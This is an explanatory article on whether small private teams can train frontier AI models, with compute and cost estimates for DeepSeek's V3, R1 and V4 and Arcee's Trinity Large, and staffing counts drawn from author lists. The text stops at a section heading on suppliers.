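# Can small private teams train frontier AI models?

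## How a frontier model is trained and how team size is counted

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the best available at a given date. Nearly all are large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). These programs learn to predict text, and their developers then turn them into assistants or into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the best-known ones, with thousands of employees and billions of dollars' worth of computing a year. Much smaller groups have also trained large models, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, an American start-up of about thirty people and several volunteer collectives. How close these groups came to the frontier, and how much they relied on earlier work by others, helps show whether a small private team could train a frontier model and whether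 it could do so unnoticed.

Whether a small private team can train a frontier model depends a good deal on which costs and people are counted. A company can quote the price of one training run and leave out the year of experiments before it, or list a paper's authors and leave out the people who wrote the training examples.

### The stages of training

The work starts with data. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a large model needs trillions of them. Data engineers download copies of much of the public web, strip out menus and advertising, remove duplicate pages and run classifiers that discard spam. They add code, books, scientific papers and, increasingly, text generated by other models. Most of this is large-scale data processing, but somebody also has to judge which text improves a model, and testing a filter requires training a model on the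 filtered data.

Researchers therefore run ablations, which are smaller experiments that change one thing, such as a filter or a detail of the network's design, to see whether it helps. They also fit scaling laws, curves that relate a model's error to its size and quantity of data, to guess whether a gain in a small model will hold in a large one. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an essay published days after V3's release in December 2024, describes common practice as thousands of runs with models of perhaps 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, some on as many as a trillion tokens. The work requires people who know which small-scale results to trust. They mostly learn this by making wrong predictions about large models.

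Pre-training is the long first stage of the main run. The model predicts the next token at every position in trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split both the model and the data across thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), which have to exchange results constantly. Meta used a cluster of more than 16,000 GPUs for Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024. Hardware fails often on a cluster that size, and a run can also become numerically unstable, with the error rising suddenly. Distributed-systems engineers write the software that divides the work, save copies of the model to restart from, and stay on call for the weeks or months of the run.

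A pre-trained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training fixes this, usually with example conversations and worked solutions first and reinforcement learning afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a test suite for a computer program. A task and its grader together form an RL environment. Post-training needs researchers who know reinforcement learning, engineers who build environments, and annotators who know medicine, law or programming well. It also takes a lot of trial and error. According to Interconnects, the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it had a satisfactory procedure for Tülu 3, its open post-training recipe.

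Throughout this process, staff evaluate successive versions of the model. They run benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), check that the questions have not leaked into the training data, and test for dangerous abilities and ways around the model's safeguards. A group with no plans to release its model could skip some of the safety testing, but it would still need to measure whether the training is working.

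### Estimating the computation

A simple formula gives the size of a pre-training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

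The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. The other blocks take up memory but do no arithmetic for that token.

Take an imaginary mixture-of-experts model with 300 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active, and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

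The time and money this takes depend on the speed of the chips and their rental price. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the figure for Nvidia's H100 chip and for the H800, the version Nvidia made for China. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 percent of the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 30 percent, the imaginary model needs about 2.5 million GPU-hours, or 53 days on 2,000 chips, and costs about $5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Across Denain and Wu's ranges for efficiency and price ($1.50 to $3.00 an hour), the same run costs about $3 million to $15 million. Meta's Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours, about twelve times as many as the imaginary model.

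The formula 6 × N × D leaves out some of the arithmetic for long texts, and it fits reinforcement learning badly. Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, which takes fewer operations per token but uses the chips much less efficiently. For a developer that spends heavily on reinforcement learning, the formula gives a lower bound on training compute.

### Costs outside the final run

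The widely reported cost of DeepSeek-V3 was about $5 million, which many companies and quite a few individuals could afford. That figure covered only the final training run, which produces the released model. DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and ablations. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI development, also counts only the final run when it estimates such costs, and leaves out the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for it.

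Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch, found that those preparations cost more than the run itself at every company for which they could find figures. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took spending on research and development (R&D) compute from the documents for their January 2026 stock-market listings and estimated the cost of the final runs of their published models.

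| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share that went to final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models the companies never released. If the imaginary model's developer spent in the same proportions, its $5 million run would imply a compute budget of roughly $22 million to $53 million, excluding salaries.

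These shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12 percent. Z.ai's total covers fees to outside compute providers but omits hardware Z.ai owns. The percentages are also shares of spending, and the final run's share of computation is probably higher because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. For DeepSeek-V3, Interconnects guessed that pre-training experiments used two to four times the reported compute, a somewhat smaller multiple that still makes the final run the smaller part.

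### Whom to count

For many models, the only public evidence of team size is the author list of the technical paper. Interconnects counted 139 technical authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper and used that number to estimate the payroll. But author lists are an unreliable measure of team size because laboratories differ in whom they credit. A list can include people who worked on the project for two weeks or who have since left, and it usually omits the staff who run the building, the accounts and the network.

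The number of research staff would be the most useful figure, but companies rarely publish it and define it differently. They do publish total employment. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which cited the company's filing with the American securities regulator. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to People Matters' *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, and Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) linked the plan to a push to sell more to businesses.

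A large part of those workforces has little to do with training models. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reported that the technical share of Anthropic's employees fell from 61 to 56 percent in a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If the share was still 56 percent in September 2026, Anthropic had about 3,000 technical employees, and many of them presumably build products or keep the service running. Anthropic's 2024 headcount may be a better yardstick for a small team, because the company trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of that year, with fewer than a thousand employees in total.

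Payroll counts also leave out outside workers. Annotators and environment builders often work for other firms, and a laboratory may use many more of them than it has researchers. Suppliers' staff contribute too, such as the technicians who replace failed chips in a rented data centre or the cloud provider's engineers who get a cluster working. A company of thirty that rents its cluster and buys its training examples therefore relies on the labour of many more people. Whether to count them depends on the purpose. An estimate of what a group must have in-house can leave them out as long as somebody will sell the service, but an estimate of how many people might notice the project should include them.

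Headcounts have also become harder to interpret recently because AI agents add to what a team can do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports from company records that by August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees direct were working about six hours for every hour the employees worked. An agent hour is not equivalent to an engineer hour, and nobody has a good way to convert between them, but a team of fifty in 2026 can clearly write more code than a team of fifty in 2023.

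### Where the frontier stands

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, so models can still be compared after the leading ones have reached the top of any single test. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, at 161. It estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer).

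Training compute is harder to determine because the leading companies no longer disclose it. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a 2025 model was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI. That is about 185 times the compute of the imaginary model above. However, a newer, more capable model does not always take more compute to train. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

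### Reaching a level, following and leading

Much of the disagreement about small teams comes from people having different goals in mind.

A team may aim for a fixed capability level, such as GPT-5's, which costs less to reach over time. Chips get cheaper per operation, and better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute. Published methods and open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) also save work. Interconnects expected that within a few years a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 for about $5.5 million in total.

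Staying some months behind the frontier is harder, since the frontier rises by those 14 points a year. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, scores 150. GPT-5 had reached that level ten months earlier, and GPT-5.5 Pro was already at 161. Kimi's uncertainty range runs from 147 to 156, so the true lag could be several months shorter. Followers have the advantage that they can read the leaders' papers, hear the rumours and train on the outputs of stronger models (distillation). Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this but Z.ai does not, and they concluded that three companies are too few to settle the question.

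To lead, a company has to find out for itself what works, which includes paying for ideas that fail. Most of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 went to this kind of exploration. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, far more than any small team spends, though that also has to cover running its models for customers.

The difference between these goals would matter most under a development ban, an international agreement that forbids frontier training outside approved projects. Published proposals would enforce a ban largely by limiting training compute and overseeing large chip clusters, on the assumption that frontier training takes too many chips and people to hide. But a covert project run by a company, a rich individual or a criminal group would only have to reach whatever fixed level the agreement treats as dangerous,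 not lead the field, and reaching that level would get cheaper as long as chips and algorithms kept improving. In a review of its findings from 2025, Epoch AI judged that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available in less than a year, which it saw as a complication for regulators. A ban would probably slow this spread, because followers rely partly on the leaders' papers, open weights and model outputs. New ones would stop appearing, though those already public would remain so. Inspectors can look for payrolls and power stations if the forbidden level takes thousands of specialists and billions of dollars, but they would have far less to look for if thirty people with a rented cluster can reach it.

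## DeepSeek: the people, chips and money behind V3 and R1

People who think a small group can build a leading model cheaply usually cite DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China. It released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model trained from V3, the following month. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old. R1 came close to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had announced four months earlier. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that R1 was worse than o1 in many cases and that OpenAI had already shown results from a much stronger successor, o3. Even so, DeepSeek was only months behind the frontier, and it published enough about its methods for outsiders to check a good part of its budget.

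### The V3 budget

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek listed the GPU-hours for each stage of training and calculated their cost at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
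| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The rental cost is hypothetical, since DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. Training took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, and the full 14.8 trillion took about 54 days. DeepSeek reported that there were no irrecoverable loss spikes and that its engineers never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The formula for training compute gives:

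C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That comes to about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip over 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 35 percent of the H800's peak of 9.89 × 10^14. This is at the top of the range that Denain and Wu consider normal. However, DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which in theory doubles the chip's speed, and the rate is only 17 percent of that higher peak. The reported hours are therefore plausible for a model of this size. Anyone can verify the size because DeepSeek released the parameters, but the token count and the GPU-hours come only from the company.

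The total leaves out the training of an early reasoning model in the R1 series, as well as the earlier research and ablations. V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours partly because DeepSeek trained V3 on that model's outputs.

Two rough methods can be used to estimate the whole compute bill. Interconnects' estimate that pre-training experiments used two to four times as much compute as the final run would add $11 million to $22 million at the same rent. If DeepSeek instead divided its spending as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did in Denain and Wu's figures, a final run of $5.6 million implies a total of $25 million to $58 million. Neither method uses data on DeepSeek's actual experiments. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives a range of published estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The higher ones probably include hardware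 that DeepSeek also used for other things.

### The R1 budget

R1 cost much less because the expensive part, pre-training, was already done. DeepSeek took the pre-trained version of V3 and first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and fixed rules scored them for correctness and format, which saved DeepSeek much of the annotation that such training usually needs. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others in its group:

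A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_16)) / std(r_1, ..., r_16)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, and A_i is its advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely. The standard method before GRPO, proximal policy optimization, estimates the advantage with a second network that is usually about as large as the model. GRPO doesn't use that network, which saves memory and computation.

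During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in several further stages, using thousands of examples that human annotators had helped rewrite and check.

The first version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, from January 2025, gave no training cost. Patel and colleagues believed the omission was deliberate and that the true figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than people thought. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version with what CTV News called the company's first estimate of R1's training cost. According to the later text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used 512 H800s for 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1.

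| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Generating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

That is about 5 percent of the GPU-hours for V3. The cost comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

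The published settings also allow an estimate of R1-Zero's compute. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total. The limit on each answer was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached the limit, the model would have generated about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. Each token takes roughly 10 operations per active parameter: two to generate it, two to run it through an older copy of the model for comparison, and six to train on it.

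C ≈ 10 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2.1 × 10^11) ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 2 percent of V3's pre-training. The estimate omits some extra arithmetic for long texts, but its token count is far too high, since DeepSeek described typical chains of reasoning as hundreds to thousands of tokens long. R1-Zero used nearly 4 percent as many GPU-hours as V3's pre-training, which is consistent with reinforcement learning using the chips less efficiently.

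The published figures are consistent with each other, and if they are right, the missing cost did not indicate a hidden cluster. But the figures come from DeepSeek, and peer reviewers do not audit a company's computers. They also exclude DeepSeek's earlier trials, whose hours it did not report. In those trials, it tested its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and scaled up when the results looked promising.

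### High-Flyer and the hardware

DeepSeek had the chips for such trials because of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using machine learning. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer had already experimented with clusters of thousands of GPUs when it bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In May 2023 it spun off DeepSeek as a separate company. High-Flyer funded the venture itself because outside investors saw no business model in it, and the two firms continued to share staff and computers.

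DeepSeek therefore did not have to raise money, find a cloud provider or promise customers a product before starting research. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on chip shipments.

Based on a count of chips, Patel and colleagues were "confident" that the GPUs had cost more than $500 million over the company's history. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s (a weaker version for China) on order. Heise's *DeepSeek*, a German report on the estimate, lists 60,000 chips in total: 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s from the grey market, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Patel and colleagues estimated that all the servers together cost about $1.6 billion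 to buy and another $944 million to run.

The lower figure is consistent with the market price that Interconnects used for an H100. At $30,000 each, the 20,000 H100s and H800s would have cost about $600 million. But this calculation depends on the chip count, which is uncertain. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed chip model to subscribers, and its public article presented the numbers as what it believed, without purchase records. A few weeks earlier, Interconnects had cited estimates ranging from the equivalent of 20,000 A100s to 50,000. The number of H100s is particularly uncertain because DeepSeek could not have bought them legally. The Decoder reported that Nvidia had confirmed delivering the H800s used for R1 before the export limits covered them, but this does not show what other chips DeepSeek had.

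The $5.6 million and $500 million figures also measure different things. The first is two months' rent for 2,048 chips, while the second is the price of the whole stock of chips that High-Flyer and DeepSeek used for trading, for serving customers and for training every model. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) wrote that experts put V3's true compute cost at closer to half a billion dollars, but that figure assigns the cost of the whole stock to one model. Buying only the 2,048 chips for the final run would have cost about $61 million at $30,000 each.

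A company with 10,000 or more modern chips can use 2,048 of them for a two-month training run and still have thousands left for experiments. A group that rented only those 2,048 chips could repeat DeepSeek's run if it already knew the recipe, but it would have little spare capacity for the experiments needed to develop it. Interconnects estimated that a year of DeepSeek's whole operation cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, but said that business costs in China were highly uncertain.

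### How DeepSeek saved compute

Meta's Llama 405B took about eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates its performance as comparable to V3's or worse. Most of the difference in GPU-hours comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Llama 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters, also about eleven times as many, and both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens.

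Other companies had built sparse models before DeepSeek, but these models are difficult to train well. The router has to spread tokens fairly evenly over the experts, the parallel blocks it chooses between. Otherwise some chips sit idle while others fall behind, and the underused experts learn little. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable number that affects only the routing. After every training step, the software lowers this number a little for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Devising this method and trusting it at full scale takes researchers who have trained many sparse models. DeepSeek had already tested most of V3's design on V2, which it released in May 2024.

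A sparse model also creates heavy network traffic, because its experts sit on different machines and each token must be sent to the ones the router picked. In V3, communication would have taken about as long as computation, leaving the chips idle half the time without a remedy. The H800 made this worse because Nvidia had slowed its chip-to-chip links to comply with export rules.

DeepSeek's answer was a scheduling method called DualPipe. It splits each piece of work into smaller steps, feeds batches into the chain of machines from both ends, and arranges the steps so that one batch's data is in transit while the chips compute on another. The engineers also limited each token to at most four machines, because links between machines were about three times slower than links inside one. They wrote their own communication code, partly in PTX, a language close to the chip's own instructions, and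 set aside part of each chip to run it. This is work for distributed-systems engineers who know a specific network and chip in detail. DeepSeek's engineers built it into HAI-LLM, a training framework they had written from scratch.

FP8, the 8-bit number format, also saves time. Most developers trained with 16-bit numbers, but multiplying 8-bit numbers is up to twice as fast. The drawback is that FP8 covers a small range, so a few unusually large values can ruin the precision of all the others. DeepSeek divided the numbers into small groups, for instance 128 values at a time, and scaled each group separately, so an outlier affects only its own group. Its engineers also found that the H800 keeps too few digits when it adds up long lists of 8-bit products, and in one test the error reached almost 2 percent. They fixed this by moving the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip after every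 128 values. They kept the most sensitive parts of the network in the older formats.

The work required skill in numerical analysis and low-level chip programming, but DeepSeek also needed compute to test whether the method worked. Its engineers compared FP8 with the 16-bit format on a model of about 16 billion parameters, trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and on one of about 230 billion, trained on 0.9 trillion. The error differed by less than 0.25 percent. When they tried a simpler way of grouping the numbers, the smaller model's training broke down in a run of about 300 billion tokens. If these test models had the same number of active parameters as the V2 models they resembled (2.4 billion and 21 billion), and DeepSeek trained each of them once per format, the comparison took about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 8 percent of the compute used to pre-train V3, and the $5.576 million figure excludes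 it.

Multi-head latent attention mainly makes a finished model cheaper to run. While a language model writes, it keeps data about every earlier token in memory, and for long texts this store becomes very large. DeepSeek's design keeps one short vector per token in each layer and reconstructs the rest when needed:

c = W × h

In this formula h is the layer's full representation of the token, W is a matrix the model learns in training, and c is the short vector that goes into memory. Patel and colleagues say this shrinks the store by about 93 percent. Pre-training does not use the store, so V3's budget benefited little. R1 did benefit, because reinforcement learning consists largely of writing answers, which does use the store. The mathematics is simple, but according to Patel and colleagues, a whole team needed several months to find a compression that does not harm the model.

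Sources disagree somewhat about how rare these skills are. Interconnects estimated that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of optimization well. Patel and colleagues agreed that DeepSeek had found things the leading laboratories had not, but said the American ones had trained in FP8 for some time and would copy anything else almost immediately. DeepSeek made copying easier by publishing its methods and even some of its failures, so a later team can learn that the simpler grouping fails without running the experiment.

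### Counting the people

Zegart and Johnston counted 223 people named on DeepSeek's five main papers from January 2024 to February 2025. They called the 31 people named on all five the Key Team. The V3 paper lists 197 contributors, of whom Zegart and Johnston counted 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance. Interconnects put the number of technical authors lower, at 139.

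In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart extended the count to seven papers by adding V3.2 and V4. The pool grew to 356 people, even though they had tightened the rule for inclusion. The Key Team still numbered 31. Anyone on all seven papers must also be on the first five, so these are probably the same 31 people, unless the new rule changed who qualified. Many technology companies lose staff quickly, so it is unusual that DeepSeek kept such a group together from January 2024 to April 2026 while rivals were eager to hire from it.

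These numbers overstate the team in some ways. The pool of 223 built up over more than a year, and its members never all worked on one model. Ten of the V3 paper's research and engineering authors had left by the time it appeared. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 in January 2025, fewer people than are named on either the V3 or R1 paper. Their figure may be too low, or the papers may list interns, contract annotators or people on High-Flyer's payroll.

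Who counts as an author also varies from paper to paper. DeepSeek's first paper named 53 people in business, compliance, annotation and design without making them authors, and 40 of them became authors on later papers. Part of the team's apparent growth therefore reflects a change in who is listed as an author. But the lists also leave out suppliers' staff and the outsiders who wrote the free software that DeepSeek used, such as vLLM, a program for running language models that was part of R1's training system.

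The R1 paper is more informative because it separates 18 core contributors from 176 others and describes what some of them did. Six people implemented the reinforcement learning system, and three oversaw the final phase of training. Four of the 18 had been the core contributors to an earlier DeepSeek paper, and all four were on every paper in the first study. A handful of people could evidently run the decisive experiments once a base model, a cluster and a data-labelling operation were in place.

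The two Hoover studies also contradict the story that DeepSeek succeeded with unknown beginners. At the time of the first study, the median member of the Key Team had 501 citations, against 338 for the researchers listed on OpenAI's o1 system card. These figures may be inaccurate because they come from OpenAlex, a public database of research papers that has probably confused a few DeepSeek researchers with other people of the same name. It placed some of them at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. A few such errors would have less effect on the broader finding that over half the researchers with a known history had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. DeepSeek recruited at Chinese universities rather than getting its knowledge by hiring a team away from an American laboratory. According to Patel and colleagues, it allegedly offered promising candidates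 more than $1.3 million.

### V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger of its two models, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

C ≈ 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro's pre-training compute is about three times V3's. At V3's cost per operation, the pre-training would cost roughly $16 million. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4 is about fifty times the figure for V4-Pro.

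DeepSeek found that V4-Pro scored slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests, and estimated from this that the model trailed the frontier by about 3 to 6 months. This is the developer's own estimate and is based on reasoning benchmarks, but DeepSeek's other results are broadly in line with it. V4-Pro also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge. In DeepSeek's internal evaluation of agent tasks, V4-Pro approached but did not match Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier, so its lag on those tasks may have been closer to six months than to three, or longer.

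The smaller model, V4-Flash, may be more relevant to a small team. It has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or three quarters of the compute used to pre-train V3. DeepSeek says it reached the level of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks when given a large token budget for reasoning. Those two models were far better than anything available when V3 came out, sixteen months before V4. But pre-training compute is only part of the cost, and V4's post-training was more elaborate than V3's. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, agent tasks and other fields, then trained one model to imitate them all.

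DeepSeek also rebuilt much of its software for V4. It kept V3's mixture-of-experts framework but changed the attention mechanism, the connections between layers and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters). Its engineers wrote new code to make the calculations exactly repeatable and built a system of isolated computers in which the model could practise agent tasks. One change to the connections between layers at first made training unstable, and the engineers had to restrict the mathematics of those connections before it would work in a deep network. DeepSeek spent modestly on each run by American standards, but it needed a growing organization to stay a few months behind the frontier.

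### A small team or a mature organization

The claim that a small team built a frontier model is strongest for R1. Eighteen core contributors used 512 chips and less than $300,000 to turn an existing model into one that roughly matched o1. The claim also has some support from V3, since about 150 people with a training run of under $6 million caught up with models from companies many times their size. These figures are consistent with the checks that outsiders can make.

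But this team, though small in this sense, had very large resources behind it. High-Flyer had owned thousands of GPUs for years before DeepSeek existed. V3 followed a series of models in which DeepSeek had tested its designs, using its own software and data centres, and R1 was built on V3 with much of the same infrastructure. Patel and colleagues were right that DeepSeek was not a side project. V3 and R1 are better described as the work of a mature organization, though one that was young, lean and unusually good. They show that frontier training does not need thousands of employees, but not that thirty people with a few million dollars could have done the same in 2024.

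A group that wants to reach V3's level now is in a better position than DeepSeek was, because it can skip most of DeepSeek's search for methods. DeepSeek's record doesn't show how many of the 148 researchers and engineers such a group would still need, because DeepSeek did not build V3 from someone else's instructions.

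## Arcee: a 400-billion-parameter model from a company of about thirty

Arcee AI, a company in San Francisco, shows more directly what a small group can do with other people's published methods. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, an open-weight language model with 400 billion parameters, after about six months of work. Tom's Hardware's *C'è vita per l'IA open-source. Lo dice Arcee AI* put the company's staff at 30. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects that 13 of them worked on the model every day.

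Mark McQuade, a former employee of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, founded Arcee in 2023 to do post-training for corporate customers. Its staff adapted other companies' open models, such as Meta's Llama, and 64 H100 chips were enough for the work. By 2025 the best open models came from China, and many of Arcee's American customers would not use them, so the company decided to make its own. It had just pre-trained AFM-4.5B, which has 4.5 billion parameters. Trinity Large is almost 90 times that size, and when Arcee released it, the company wrote that it "had never pretrained anything remotely like this before".

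### The run and its compute

Arcee first trained two smaller mixture-of-experts models, partly to find problems while they were still cheap to fix. Trinity Nano has 1 billion active parameters and Trinity Mini has 3 billion, and Arcee trained each on 10 trillion tokens. It then trained Trinity Large on 2,048 of Nvidia's new B300 chips. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens.

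C ≈ 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Trinity Large used about 40 percent as much compute as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, its largest for any 2025 model, is about 380 times the figure for Trinity Large. Mini and Nano together add 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 18 percent of Trinity Large's compute.

Pre-training took 33 days, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, which works out to about 1.6 million GPU-hours. Each chip therefore averaged about 2.3 × 10^14 operations per second. DeepSeek got 3.4 × 10^14 on the H800, an older and much slower chip. At that rate, Arcee would have finished in 22 days. Some of the gap comes from the number format, since DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits and Arcee fell back to 16. Trinity Large is also unusually sparse, so each chip does less arithmetic for the data it moves.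 But Atkins said that much of the software did not yet support the B300 properly and his team knew it was not getting the most out of the chips. Arcee chose them anyway because it saw no other way to finish by January.

### What the $20 million covered

Arcee said, in a statement quoted by Interconnects, that its $20 million paid for compute, salaries, data, storage and operations, and produced four models. The fourth is presumably AFM-4.5B. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, also reported that the money covered the company's whole 2025 line-up. The figure therefore covers much more than DeepSeek's $5.6 million, which was for V3's final run. Some press reports attached Arcee's figure to the 33-day run alone. VentureBeat, for instance, wrote that Arcee had trained the model for about that sum "over just 33 days".

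Arcee did not give a separate cost for the final run. Assuming a B300 rented for $3 to $6 an hour, the 33 days cost $5 million to $10 million, or a quarter to a half of everything Arcee spent. That share is higher than at any of the three companies Denain and Wu examined, even though Arcee's total includes salaries. Arcee probably ran far fewer experiments because it took most of its design from other developers' papers.

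The $20 million includes whatever Arcee paid its data supplier, DatologyAI, but that may be less than the data cost to make. Atkins noted that a successful model was also good publicity for DatologyAI, so the supplier may have charged Arcee less.

Reports also differ on what share of Arcee's capital went into the project. The Decoder put it at roughly half of the venture capital the company had raised, and Tom's Hardware's total of about $50 million would make it 40 percent. Forbes' *Najbolji otvoreni AI modeli dolaze iz Kine. Ovaj startup želi to promijeniti*, citing the database PitchBook, gave a total of only $30 million. That is almost exactly the sum of the two rounds in VentureBeat's *Small Language Models Rising as Arcee AI lands $24M Series A* (2024), so it probably omits a later round that Arcee announced in 2025. McQuade himself put the share at 65 to 70 percent, apparently of cash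 in hand. According to Dina, Arcee had $30 million in the bank when it made the decision, and 65 to 70 percent of that is $19.5 million to $21 million.

Many rich individuals could afford this. Arcee bet it on a single attempt and also gave up most of its customer work, because the researchers who did that work were the ones it needed to train the model.

### Suppliers and borrowed work

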